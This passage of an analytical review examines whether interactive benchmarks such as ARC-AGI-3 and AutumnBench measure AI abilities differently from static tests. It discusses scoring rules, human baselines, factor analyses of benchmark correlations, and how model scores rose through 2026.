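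Yue and colleagues also gave the models 52 hard maths problems. In the interactive version, a model could ask a judge whether an intermediate step was right. In the comparison version, it made independent attempts at the whole problem, using roughly the same number of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Success with independent attempts was about 20% to 50% lower, and they conclude that repeated attempts underestimate ability. But the judge had a reference derivation to check steps against, and this help, which was missing from the independent attempts, may explain some of the gap. Because the token budgets were matched, Grok 4.1 Fast got only one independent attempt, compared with up to 20 rounds of checking. Grok was also the judge, and it came first in the interactive version with 76.9%. Using other judges did not change the order of three other models, but that check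 did not include Grok as a player.

In a third task, models rebuilt a web page from a vague description, with one yes-or-no question after each draft. Going from a single round to twenty raised Grok's score from 53.2 to 57.1, but Kimi's only from 48.9 to 49.0. Some of the gain could come from the extra drafts rather than the feedback, but the difference between the two models is at least a hint that some use feedback better than others.

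The remaining two tasks, poker and a repeated game of trust, have no static version, but they show that a model's score on one interactive task may be a poor predictor of its score on another. Qwen3-max, which came last in the story puzzles, had the best average payoff in the trust game. In poker, Gemini won 31.8 chips a hand and Grok 27.9, but the standard deviations across ten tables were 42.4 and 53.5, so their order is very weak evidence of which plays better.

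### Different tasks for the same models

Other studies give the same models static and interactive tests, but the tasks differ as well as the format. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) compared eight open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The static tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BBH, a mixed set of reasoning problems. The interactive tests were dialogue games such as Taboo and Wordle. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B scored close together on the static tests but far apart on several games. Momentè and colleagues take this as a sign that games separate models better.

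They then used existing tests of particular cognitive abilities to find out what the two kinds of score have in common. Logical and causal reasoning correlated with both. Working memory correlated significantly only with the game scores, which fits the case for interactive tests. Planning correlated more strongly with the static scores, which counts against the view that planning is the main thing static tests miss. The working memory and planning results are both weak evidence. Eight models give 28 pairs, and this type of correlation is significant only if the two tests put about 23 of those pairs in the same order, so a couple of pairs can determine whether a result is significant. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which may have hurt them more on some tests than on others.

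The sharpest contrast is between two ARC Prize benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, consists of harder grid puzzles in the original static format. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* announcement reports a verified score of 77.1% on it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 0.40% on the interactive games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the best AI score at 0.26% and human performance at 100%.

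Scores this low can't rank the models. The technology site The Decoder reported the launch figures in March 2026, and ARC Prize's paper of April has different ones:

| Model | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Opus went from third place to first. The next generation of models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

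Interaction is only one possible cause of the gap between 77% and 0.4%, because the two benchmarks are also scored differently. On ARC-AGI-2, a solver gets two attempts at each test grid, with no penalty for a slow solution (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). ARC-AGI-3 divides a human baseline number of actions by the agent's number and squares the result, so an agent that finished every level of every game with five times as many actions as the baseline would score 4%. Inefficiency doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because earlier models had mostly failed to finish the games at all. When Claude Opus 5 later solved five of the 25 public games for the first time, The Decoder put the total solved at six.

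The puzzles were also more familiar than the games. Developers had been able to practise on ARC's grid format since 2019, with 400 public training puzzles, and the Foundation suspects that models had in effect trained on large numbers of similar ones. The games were new, and the private ones used for scoring were deliberately made different from the public examples. The games also add difficulty, with several mechanics to combine, no stated goal and a history that grows with each turn. Any of these differences could also lower scores on a static test.

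A tester could isolate the effect of interaction by presenting one game in three ways. The first version would state the rules and ask for a winning sequence of moves. The second would supply a recording of someone exploring the game, and the third would let the model explore for itself. If all three used the same measure of success, the difference in scores between the second and third would be a much better estimate of the value of interaction than the difference between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 scores.

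The contrast was also short-lived. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### A single general factor

Models mostly rank similarly on static and interactive tests, which suggests that the two kinds of test don't measure quite different things. The research group Epoch AI compared scores across its collection of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The figure was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

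Factor analysis takes this further by asking how much of the variation in scores a single underlying quantity could account for. The answers depend on the models and tests:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance.
- An earlier study of language models, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), arrived at 65.6%.
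- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got 90% for 19 models on five static benchmarks. With four benchmarks the share was 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among the latest group, which contained only four models.

For comparison, Krakauer gives 40% to 60% as typical for human intelligence tests.

Benchmarks can share a general factor and still differ in smaller ways. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one factor behind all the benchmarks it analysed, but also an extra link between MMLU and a set of school maths problems, probably because MMLU also contains maths questions.

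Most of these studies provide little evidence about interaction because their benchmarks are largely static. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is more useful because it includes both static and interactive benchmarks. Its first component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible, accounts for about half of it. This component gives similar weight to GPQA Diamond, a set of fixed science questions (0.30), BALROG, a set of games (0.27), and SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software (0.23). So performance on the games and performance on the science questions seem to have a lot in common.

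The second component is much weaker and only borderline significant, but it is the one that matters for this dispute. It gives positive weight to simulated office work, tasks on a computer desktop and building factories in the game Factorio, and negative weight to visual tests and very hard maths. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. The component could reflect something that interactive tests pick up and static ones miss, but it could equally reflect what one company chose to train for.

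*APTBench* (2025) reports a much sharper split between static and interactive results. It compared five static benchmarks of knowledge, coding and maths with three interactive ones: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (where agents work through a command line) and simulated customer service. Most of the correlations were weak and negative. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference from Epoch AI's figures. Models of similar overall strength differ little on the common factor, so the remaining differences in their scores mainly reflect noise and developers' different priorities.

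### High correlations between different abilities

Epoch AI warns about the reverse problem. A benchmark with models from 2019 to 2025 will correlate highly with almost any other benchmark of that kind, because the newest models beat the oldest at nearly everything. An invented example with six models shows how misleading this can be:

| Model | Year | Static score | Interactive score |
|---|---|---|---|
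| A | 2024 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 2024 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 2025 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 2025 | 50 | 60 |
| E | 2026 | 90 | 80 |
| F | 2026 | 80 | 90 |

Across all six models, the correlation between static and interactive scores is 0.92. Within each year, however, the model with the better static score has the worse interactive score, so someone choosing between E and F for agentic work by static score would pick the wrong one.

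Krakauer draws a related distinction between a general factor as a statistical summary and as a cause. Scores may rise together because one ability drives them all, or because developers work on many separate abilities at once. Epoch AI points out that benchmark scores would look much the same either way.

A modest correlation between two tests doesn't prove that they measure different abilities. If each test is so noisy that a second version of it would correlate with the first at only 0.73, two such tests of the same ability would also correlate at about 0.73, which is Epoch AI's median.

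One can learn more by deliberately changing one ability and checking whether the other score moves. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, did something close to this with the kind of conversation that Laban and Hayashi studied. They trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to instructions given piecemeal as they already did to the whole instruction at once. Afterwards, the models' performance in piecemeal conversations reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, which stayed largely the same. The training may have fixed only a narrow habit, such as answering too early, but a static benchmark would have shown almost none of the improvement.

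## Unfamiliar games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

In the conversation experiments, the models already knew how to do the tasks but weren't given all the details. ARC-AGI-3 gives an agent a screen and a list of permitted actions, but no description of the task. The agent has to decide for itself which evidence to collect, and this is where interaction seemed hardest to replace earlier in the argument.

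### What the agent sees and does

The screen is a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. A game offers some of seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any of the 4,096 cells. Nothing moves until the agent acts, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

The agent gets no rules, but the launch prompt, given in *ARC-AGI-3*, tells it that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. It can therefore leave notes for itself. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, human testers got the same prompt and list of actions, and nobody told them that the games were related to ARC.

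Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that players can sometimes complete by pressing buttons at random. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, and the designers consider it a flaw if a game only scales up a single mechanic. In ls20, the player must change the shape of a key before leaving. Someone who gets out of level 1 by luck doesn't know why the exit opened and will probably get stuck soon afterwards.

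The designers also try to keep acquired knowledge out of the games. The games may use objects that persist, simple geometry, intuitive physics such as gravity, and the idea that some things pursue goals. They avoid letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". The designers don't fully succeed, since the first level of ls20 gives the player three lives, a rule familiar from arcade games. Some human testers probably had a head start.

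The benchmark has 135 games in three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people the format |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing commercial models over the internet |
| Fully private | 55 | ARC Prize's competition |

The public games are easier than the hidden ones. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had verified scores of 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. One prizewinner in the 2026 competition also found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly (ARC Prize, 2026).

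### The four target abilities in one game

The game ls20 involves all four abilities the Foundation set out to test. Exploring means stepping on an unknown object to see what happens. Modelling means working out that the object changes the key's shape each time, and expecting the same on the next level. Goal-setting means guessing that the aim is to match the key to the exit. Planning means finding a route that gives the key the right shape and reaches the exit before the step counter runs out. The Foundation includes changing course after a surprise under "planning and execution".

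Players show continual updating when they give up a wrong rule or carry a right one to the next level, though ARC-AGI-3 has no separate heading for it. The Foundation's default software, now called the Standard harness, lets a model keep notes throughout one game. As with Rodionov's agent, the scores are evidence about learning within a game, not across games.

### Checks for novelty and luck

A new game has to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. To check for overlap within the set, the Foundation takes one program that solves game A and another that solves game B, then looks for a single program that solves both. If that program is at least 50% shorter than the two separate programs combined, the games are probably too similar.

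This rule is lenient. Suppose each solution takes 100 lines, and 90 of those lines are the same in both. A joint program needs the 90 shared lines plus ten for each game, or 110 in all, which is 45% shorter than 200, so the pair passes. The saving reaches 50% only if the second game needs no new lines. If the programs are already as short as possible, the rule rejects only games that are effectively copies. Real programs are somewhat longer than necessary, and the team reviews every concept before anyone builds it, so the games may well be more varied than the rule requires.

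To check that levels can't be won by luck, a program plays each game at random for up to a million steps, and it must not beat any level after the tutorial. A second program maps a level as a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each action, and uses it to estimate a random player's chance of winning. The Foundation limits that chance to 1 in 10,000. A random player has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of ls20, so tutorial levels are evidently exempt.

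These checks rule out winning by blind luck, but not by systematic search. StochasticGoose, which won a preview competition in the summer of 2025, trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and concentrated on those. It scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels. The runner-up built a graph of the screens it had seen and scored 6.71%. The Foundation describes both as exploring as much as they could to try to hit on a winning combination. The Foundation's main defence against that approach is how it scores the games.

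### Counting actions against people

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level, let *h* be the human baseline number of actions and *a* the agent's number. The level score is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²),

or 0 if the agent doesn't finish the level. A game's score weights each level by its number. If the game has *n* levels and the agent completes the first *k*, the game score is

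*E* = min( (1 + 2 + … + *k*)/(1 + 2 + … + *n*), (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ)/(1 + 2 + … + *n*) ).

The first term is a ceiling, so an agent cannot make up for levels it fails to complete by being very quick on the others. The benchmark score is the average of *E* over all games.

For a game with five levels, the calculation might go like this:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
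|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.5 out of a possible 15, so the game score is 36.7%. The ceiling for completing four of the five levels is 10/15, or 66.7%, so it doesn't affect this score. The unfinished level lowers the score by 33 points, and the two slow levels lower it by another 30.

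The Foundation scores each level separately because levels differ so much in length. In the game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so a total for the whole game would mostly reflect level 6. The Foundation squares the ratio because it thinks half credit for taking twice as many actions would be too generous.

*ARC-AGI-3* is inconsistent about the cap on level scores. Its text sets the maximum at 115%, but its formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.15², or about 132%. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, sets the maximum at 115%. The difference matters because extra credit from fast levels can offset a slow one. With a 115% cap, an agent that earned the maximum on every level but the fourth could take 30% more actions than the baseline on that level and still score 100% for the game. Under the paper's formula,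 it could take nearly three times as many actions as the baseline.

To save money, the Foundation also stops an agent on any level once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline. The Foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, which is right given the squaring. But a zero shows only that the agent didn't solve the level within that limit, and it might have solved it with more actions.

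### What "humans score 100%" means

The human score of 100% in the launch announcement does not describe a typical player.

The Foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a cutoff at 30. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them, working independently, finished every level. "100%" means that every game passed this test. The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on people and ended up with 135, revising or dropping those that were too hard.

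ARC Prize has published the number of attempts and successes for each public game. Players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), even though the public games are the easier ones. Everybody finished r11l, but only two of 14 people finished bp35 and only two of 12 finished sp80. Most sp80 players completed at most two of its six levels. Even if all 12 had matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average score on sp80 would have been at most 35%.

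These figures may slightly overstate human performance. An attempt counted only if the player took more than 30 actions, and the Foundation excluded some participants who rushed through the games without much effort. Both rules are reasonable if the aim is to measure what people can do when they try, but the AI average still includes agents that waste their turns.

The baseline for each level is the upper-median number of actions among the people who completed it. If four or five people complete a level, the third-fastest sets the baseline. Because people who got stuck don't count, the "median human" on a late level is a good deal better than the median person who started the game. On the last level of bp35, for example, only two of the 14 players finished, and the slower of them sets the baseline.

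Until April 2026, the Foundation used the second-fastest player as the baseline. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice and could not know which option led to the shortest solution. With such a tight baseline, one unlucky guess could dominate a player's score. The old cap of 100% per level had a similar fault, because someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% overall. Changing the baseline and the cap added about half a percentage point to scores for both people and AI, which is small now but was as large as the best model's entire score in March.

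### From below 1% to 81%

Scores with the Standard harness and its predecessor rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

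The June figure comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, and the Opus 5 figure from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December scores and also gives 49.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Chollet put Astra's September score at 66% in a post, while the Foundation's published table has 62.7%.

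Scores over time are not perfectly comparable, because the Foundation reworded its prompt at about the time it tested Opus 4.8. The new prompt explicitly invited models to carry notes forward, whereas the launch prompt had only mentioned that replies would carry over. This change might explain part of the early improvement, but it can hardly explain the rise from 7.8% to 81.2%, which came afterwards.

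With only 55 games, scores also depend partly on chance. If an agent does either very well or very badly on most games, a score of around 70% has a standard error of up to six points. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore only suggestive, but the rise in scores since March is far too large to be noise.

The early scores were a poor guide to how the next models would perform. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the 7.8% in July "scandalous", but about two months later the best score was 62.7%. Some people had read the early scores as a sign of a deep limit. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation attributed the gap partly to weak exploration, poor revision of hypotheses and inefficient planning. The low scores were accurate for those models in that setup, though OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the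 setup for much of the problem.

The Foundation's study of failed games has held up better, because it describes particular mistakes. For this it went through replays and reasoning from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, 160 runs in all according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize lists three common failures:

- The model notices which action caused a change, but draws the wrong general rule from it.
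- It mistakes the game for another one that it knows from training.
- It completes a level without learning what made it succeed, and so can't use the lesson on the next.

The first is a failure of world modelling and the third is a failure of updating. Evaluators could identify which failure was happening from the trajectories, but not from the score of 0.43%. This is fairly good support for the view that they should look at how an agent plays, not only at whether it wins.

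The reason scores then rose so fast is less clear. Anthropic has not explained the jump with Opus 5, and The Decoder names targeted training data and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as plausible causes. Developers can't train on the test games, which are kept secret, but they can build thousands of similar games and train on those. The Foundation regards this as a form of overfitting and says its official leaderboard will try to discount it. It's hard to see how, since the Foundation accesses the models only through the developers' interfaces and does not see their training data.

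The leaderboard alone can't show whether the rise came mostly from practice on similar games or from broader improvements. If it came mostly from practice, the 81% score is evidence about turn-based puzzles on a coloured grid, and weaker evidence about unfamiliar environments in general. If it came from broader improvements, the gains should carry over to interactive tests that look nothing like ARC. A strong result doesn't require the most advanced commercial models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used specially built software to get an open model to 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. All learning during a game took place in the model's context and files.

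### Astra's rules and action counts

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules, and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. For ls20, such a rule might be "stepping on the object moves the key to the next shape in the cycle". With this rule, the agent can predict what will happen in positions it has never been in, which it can't do with a stored graph of past screens. By that standard the rules are a world model, though only of the parts of the game that the agent needed to win.

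The rules a model writes in its notes may not determine its moves. One could test this by changing a rule in the notes and seeing whether the model's play changes to match, or by asking the model to predict the result of an action that nobody has tried.

The action counts provide some indirect support. ARC Prize says that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This can't refer to all semi-private levels with the Standard harness, because Astra scored 62.7% there, and an agent that beat the baseline on 96% of those levels would score above 90%. The figure probably comes from the other harness that the Foundation tried, with which Astra scored 99.9%, or covers only the levels that Astra completed. Either way, an agent that tried actions mostly at random and remembered the results would need far more actions than a person, so Astra must have ruled out most actions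 without trying them.

It could do so by thinking for longer, which costs nothing in RHAE. The Foundation doesn't count reasoning, tool calls or anything else that leaves the game unchanged. It ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. With the Standard harness, the results were:

| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
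| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

The same model scored 24 points higher just by using more reasoning. It also cost less to run, because it chose better moves and so needed fewer turns, each of which costs money.

Counting actions but not thinking is defensible, because people's thinking isn't counted either, and in many real settings actions are what can do damage or waste money. But "as efficient as a human" then applies only to actions. At maximum effort, Astra's run cost about $475 a game. The human testers attempted about nine games per session, so their basic pay comes to around $14 a game. Someone who cares about the total cost of learning a new task would compare the two very differently.

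### What a single score leaves open

A total RHAE score combines the four abilities and does not show which of them an agent lacks. Three quite different agents could each score 20% on a set of five-level games:

- One completes the first two levels of every game as fast as the human baseline and always gets stuck on the third.
- Another completes every level of every game, but takes about 2.2 times as many actions as the baseline.
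- A third plays one game in five perfectly and can't finish a single level of the others.

The first agent may be unable to combine mechanics, or may have passed the early levels without understanding them. The second seems to learn the rules and goals well enough but then wastes actions. The third might be recognising games like those it trained on. Level-by-level results are more useful than the total because they would distinguish these agents.

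Even on a single level, the score does not separate learning the rules from using them. If someone who already knows the rules can finish in 12 actions and the human baseline is 20, a typical successful player spends about eight actions on exploration and false starts. An agent that takes 40 actions might have spent 28 on experiments and then followed the best route, or it might have understood the game after eight actions, then planned badly and needed 32 more. Both would score 0.25. The Foundation estimates the fewest actions an informed player would need and compares that with human action counts to describe how much people explore, but RHAE does not use this comparison.

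The score is better evidence of the abilities in combination than of any one of them. An agent that completes nearly every level of dozens of hidden games, in about as many actions as successful human players, must have explored, found the goals and acted on what it found. Failure is harder to interpret, because an agent that plans well but never works out the goal scores zero, the same as one that can't plan at all.

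High scores also show less about planning than they seem to. The designers meant people to finish each game within about 20 minutes, and most games take only a few minutes. The rules are deterministic and the goals fixed, so an agent that has worked out the mechanics can often calculate the remaining moves. ARC Prize acknowledges that the benchmark has a "tightly bounded scope and format" and lacks the open-endedness of the real world. It called Astra's result a step change but was "not claiming that it is AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

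According to Faisal, the Foundation aims to launch the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. In September, ARC Prize had said it was looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better at making further improvements. Scoring will be harder than for the current games, where a program can check whether a level has ended and count the moves.

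## Tests that question an agent about the world it has explored

An agent can win a game while knowing little about how the game works, as ARC Prize's replay harness does. An agent that understands a game can still lose because it plans badly or runs out of moves. A tester can find out what an agent has learned by letting it explore and then asking it something it had no particular reason to prepare for.

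In the clicking game, for example, the tester might ask whether any sequence of actions can bring a cleared square back. A player could win every level without learning this. The question is an environment-level query, meaning that its answer depends on how the whole environment works and not on one trajectory.

### From a question to a playable test

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a general procedure for such questions. The paper defines a query as a function *q*: 𝔐 → 𝒴, which takes a whole environment from the set 𝔐 and returns an answer from the set 𝒴. For example, "Can a player get from this state to that one?" is a query whose answer is "yes" or "no".

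A program can't easily mark answers in ordinary language, and a fixed symbolic format would suit some agents better than others. WorldTest therefore turns each query into a modified copy of the environment with a goal, so that the agent answers by acting. A rule τ(*M*, ξ) = (*M*′, *R*, *H*) does the conversion. *M* is the original environment, ξ the details of the particular question, *M*′ the modified copy, *R* the scoring rule and *H* the number of steps. A test has six steps:

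1. The tester tells the agent what type of test will follow, such as reaching a target picture, but not which picture.
2. The agent explores *M*. It has no goal and gets no reward, may reset the environment as often as it likes, and decides for itself when to stop.
3. The tester draws ξ and builds *M*′, *R* and *H*.
4. The agent forms a policy for *M*′ from what it has learned.
5. The agent carries out that policy in *M*′ for *H* steps.
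6. A program applies *R* to the resulting trajectory.

In ARC-AGI-3, exploring uses up actions and lowers the score, but here it carries no penalty. The agent also can't tailor its exploration to one target, because it doesn't know the target yet. Step 4 is an idealisation, since a language model chooses one action at a time, with access to its notes from step 2, rather than handing over a finished policy.

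### One grid world in three tests

Warrier and colleagues used this procedure to build AutumnBench, a set of 43 grid worlds ranging from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells. Some imitate simple physics or well-known games, while others involve tools, abstract rules or other agents. Eighteen of the worlds involve chance. Each world has three tests, for a total of 129 problems.

One of the simplest worlds, code-named 6JVMF, has a seven-line program and shows the player a black 16 by 16 grid with one blue cell. Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from exploring it show how a model goes wrong. When the model pressed "right", the cell moved from (7, 7) to (6, 7), so the model noted that the controls were reversed. When "up" and "down" seemed to move the cell left as well, it decided that only "left" moved the cell right. At the edge of the grid, the cell went back and forth whichever key the model pressed. Clicking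 seemed to do nothing. The model then moved on to the test.

In **masked-frame prediction**, the agent steps through a recording in which part of the grid is hidden towards the end, then picks which of six pictures belongs in the hidden part of the last frame. In the 6JVMF recording, the blue cell moved on each of the first nine steps even though nobody pressed anything, so the keys probably never controlled it. The program involves chance and has only one rule that responds to an event, which is hardly enough for four keys with different effects, so the cell most likely drifts at random. The agent might have discovered this by waiting for a single turn during exploration, but the notes don't record it doing so.

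Nothing the agent does changes the recording, so this test is a static question about a world that the agent explored interactively.

In the **change detection** test, the agent plays a copy of the world in which one rule changes at some point. It has to report the change and then pick the first frame that shows it. That frame must be impossible under the old rules, not just unlikely. In 6JVMF, for example, a tester could make the cell jump two places at once, but could not just make it drift left more often. An agent that wrongly believes the keys control the cell would have trouble, because ordinary drifting would already look like a rule change to it.

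If the change happens at step *t*\* and the agent names step *t*, it scores 0 for naming a step more than one too early and 1 for naming *t*\* or the step before. For a later step the score is

1.377 / (1 − (*t*/*t*\*) e^(−*t*/*t*\*)) − 1.178.

If a change happens at step 20, an agent that names step 30 scores 0.89, one that names step 40 scores 0.71 and one that names step 60 scores 0.44. The score never falls below about 0.2, however late the named step is.

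In the planning problems, the agent sees a target pattern for part of the grid and has to produce it. A program checks the grid after every move, so the agent can succeed by accident. In problem 6JVMF, an agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the target in every one of about 50 runs, so solving that problem is not evidence of a world model. The random agent did equally well on eight other planning problems.

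### People far ahead, models near chance

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. They also ran five models from 2025, once per problem to limit the cost. People scored 90.2% and the models between 15.7% and 27.5%, and people did better in all three types of test. Because effort varied a lot among the participants, the human figure uses the 80th-percentile score on each problem, so it isn't the score of any one person. On a pass-or-fail problem, the human score can be perfect even if only about a quarter of the people who tried it succeeded.

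They later tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026, which scored 39.9% overall. The bottom row of the table shows the score an agent could get without knowing any rules.

| | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
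| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Guessing or random play | 16.7% | at least 16% | 39.9% |

The masked-frame figure in that row is the one-in-six chance of guessing correctly, and the planning figure comes from the random agent. The change-detection figure follows from the scoring rule. On average, the random agent triggers the change within 1,000 steps in 80% of cases, and naming the last step would score at least 0.2 in each of those cases.

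None of the 2025 models matched the random agent at planning. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the models probably took far fewer than 1,000 steps. But no model was clearly better at change detection than an agent that blindly waits and then names the last step. The masked-frame scores are easier to interpret. With 43 problems, the standard error for random guessing is 5.7 points, so Opus 4.6 is far above chance, while the two Gemini models' scores could be luck. The gap between people and models is too large to be noise, but most of these scores show little about how much the weaker models had learned.

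Low scores don't always mean a bad world model either. Warrier and colleagues gave another agent a perfect world model, the true program of every world, and it still scored below people on all three types of test. Its planner searched at most ten moves deep, and in change detection it chose its actions at random. WorldTest stops an agent from getting by with knowledge of a single goal, but its scores still depend on both what the agent has learned and how well it reasons from that knowledge.

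Opus 4.6 was the first model to score above zero on two of the worlds, but every model scored zero on every test in 12 others. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen a great deal since Opus 4.6 was released, so that model's 39.9% on AutumnBench is a poor guide to how the models of late 2026 would score.

The wording of the prompt might also matter. Warrier and colleagues tried three other prompts on eight of the worlds and concluded that the models' abilities mattered more than the wording. But Claude 4 Sonnet's average ranged from 6% to 26% depending on the prompt. Some of that variation is noise, since there were only 24 problems, but a test this small can't rule out a large benefit from a better prompt.

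Warrier and colleagues also compared the models' AutumnBench results with their scores on other benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.89 with SWE-bench Verified, an interactive test of software work; 0.70 with GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions; and 0.26 with AIME 2025, a maths competition. These figures roughly fit the idea that AutumnBench measures something that software work needs and static tests capture less well, but six models are far too few to establish it. Change detection scores correlated only weakly with the other benchmarks that had results for more than three models. Warrier and colleagues suggest that change detection needs counterfactual reasoning, which those benchmarks don't test directly. A simpler explanation is that the models' change detection scores were close to those of blind play, so their ranking was mostly luck.

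### Resets, waiting and stubborn beliefs

Warrier and colleagues attribute people's lead to better experiments and better revision of beliefs. Resets and waiting made up about 25% of people's actions during exploration. Warrier and colleagues put the figure for the models at under 7%, although they also report 11.5% for o3. Both actions can be very informative, because waiting shows what the world does by itself and a reset lets the player repeat an experiment with one thing changed.

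These percentages can mislead because they count distinct actions, not how often an agent takes them. Fifty resets count once, but each different cell an agent clicks on counts separately, so an agent that clicks all over the grid will have a low share of resets even if it resets constantly. A separate count did find that people reset more often than models. The waiting figures are harder to compare. People's games ran at three to eight frames a second, and the software recorded a wait whenever a person did nothing. The models' games stood still until the model acted, so a model waited only if it chose to.

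People's actions around resets are better evidence that they were experimenting. Warrier and colleagues compared the actions just before and just after each reset and measured the fraction that recurred in the same order. If a player presses right, right and up, resets, and then presses right, right and down, two of the three actions recur and the ratio is 0.67. The average was 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. This is consistent with people rerunning an experiment with a small variation. But the automatic waits also count as actions here, so pauses before and after a reset would look like repetition, and the human figure is probably somewhat too high.

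A similar doubt applies to their measure of focus, which is low when an agent repeats a few actions and high when it spreads its actions evenly. People had lower values, especially towards the end of exploration. Warrier and colleagues take this as a sign of more effective learning, but an agent that only ever pressed one key would have the lowest possible value.

They also measured the share of a world's conditional rules that were triggered at least once during exploration, which was 92.5% for people and between 69.3% and 82.5% for the five 2025 models. Four of the five models scored significantly higher in worlds where their coverage was higher, though an easy world could raise both. The gap in coverage between people and models is much smaller than the gap in scores. Claude 4 Sonnet triggered more than four-fifths of the rules but got about a quarter of the marks. Seeing a rule at work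 once may not be enough to identify it, but the models seem to have failed largely at interpreting what they saw.

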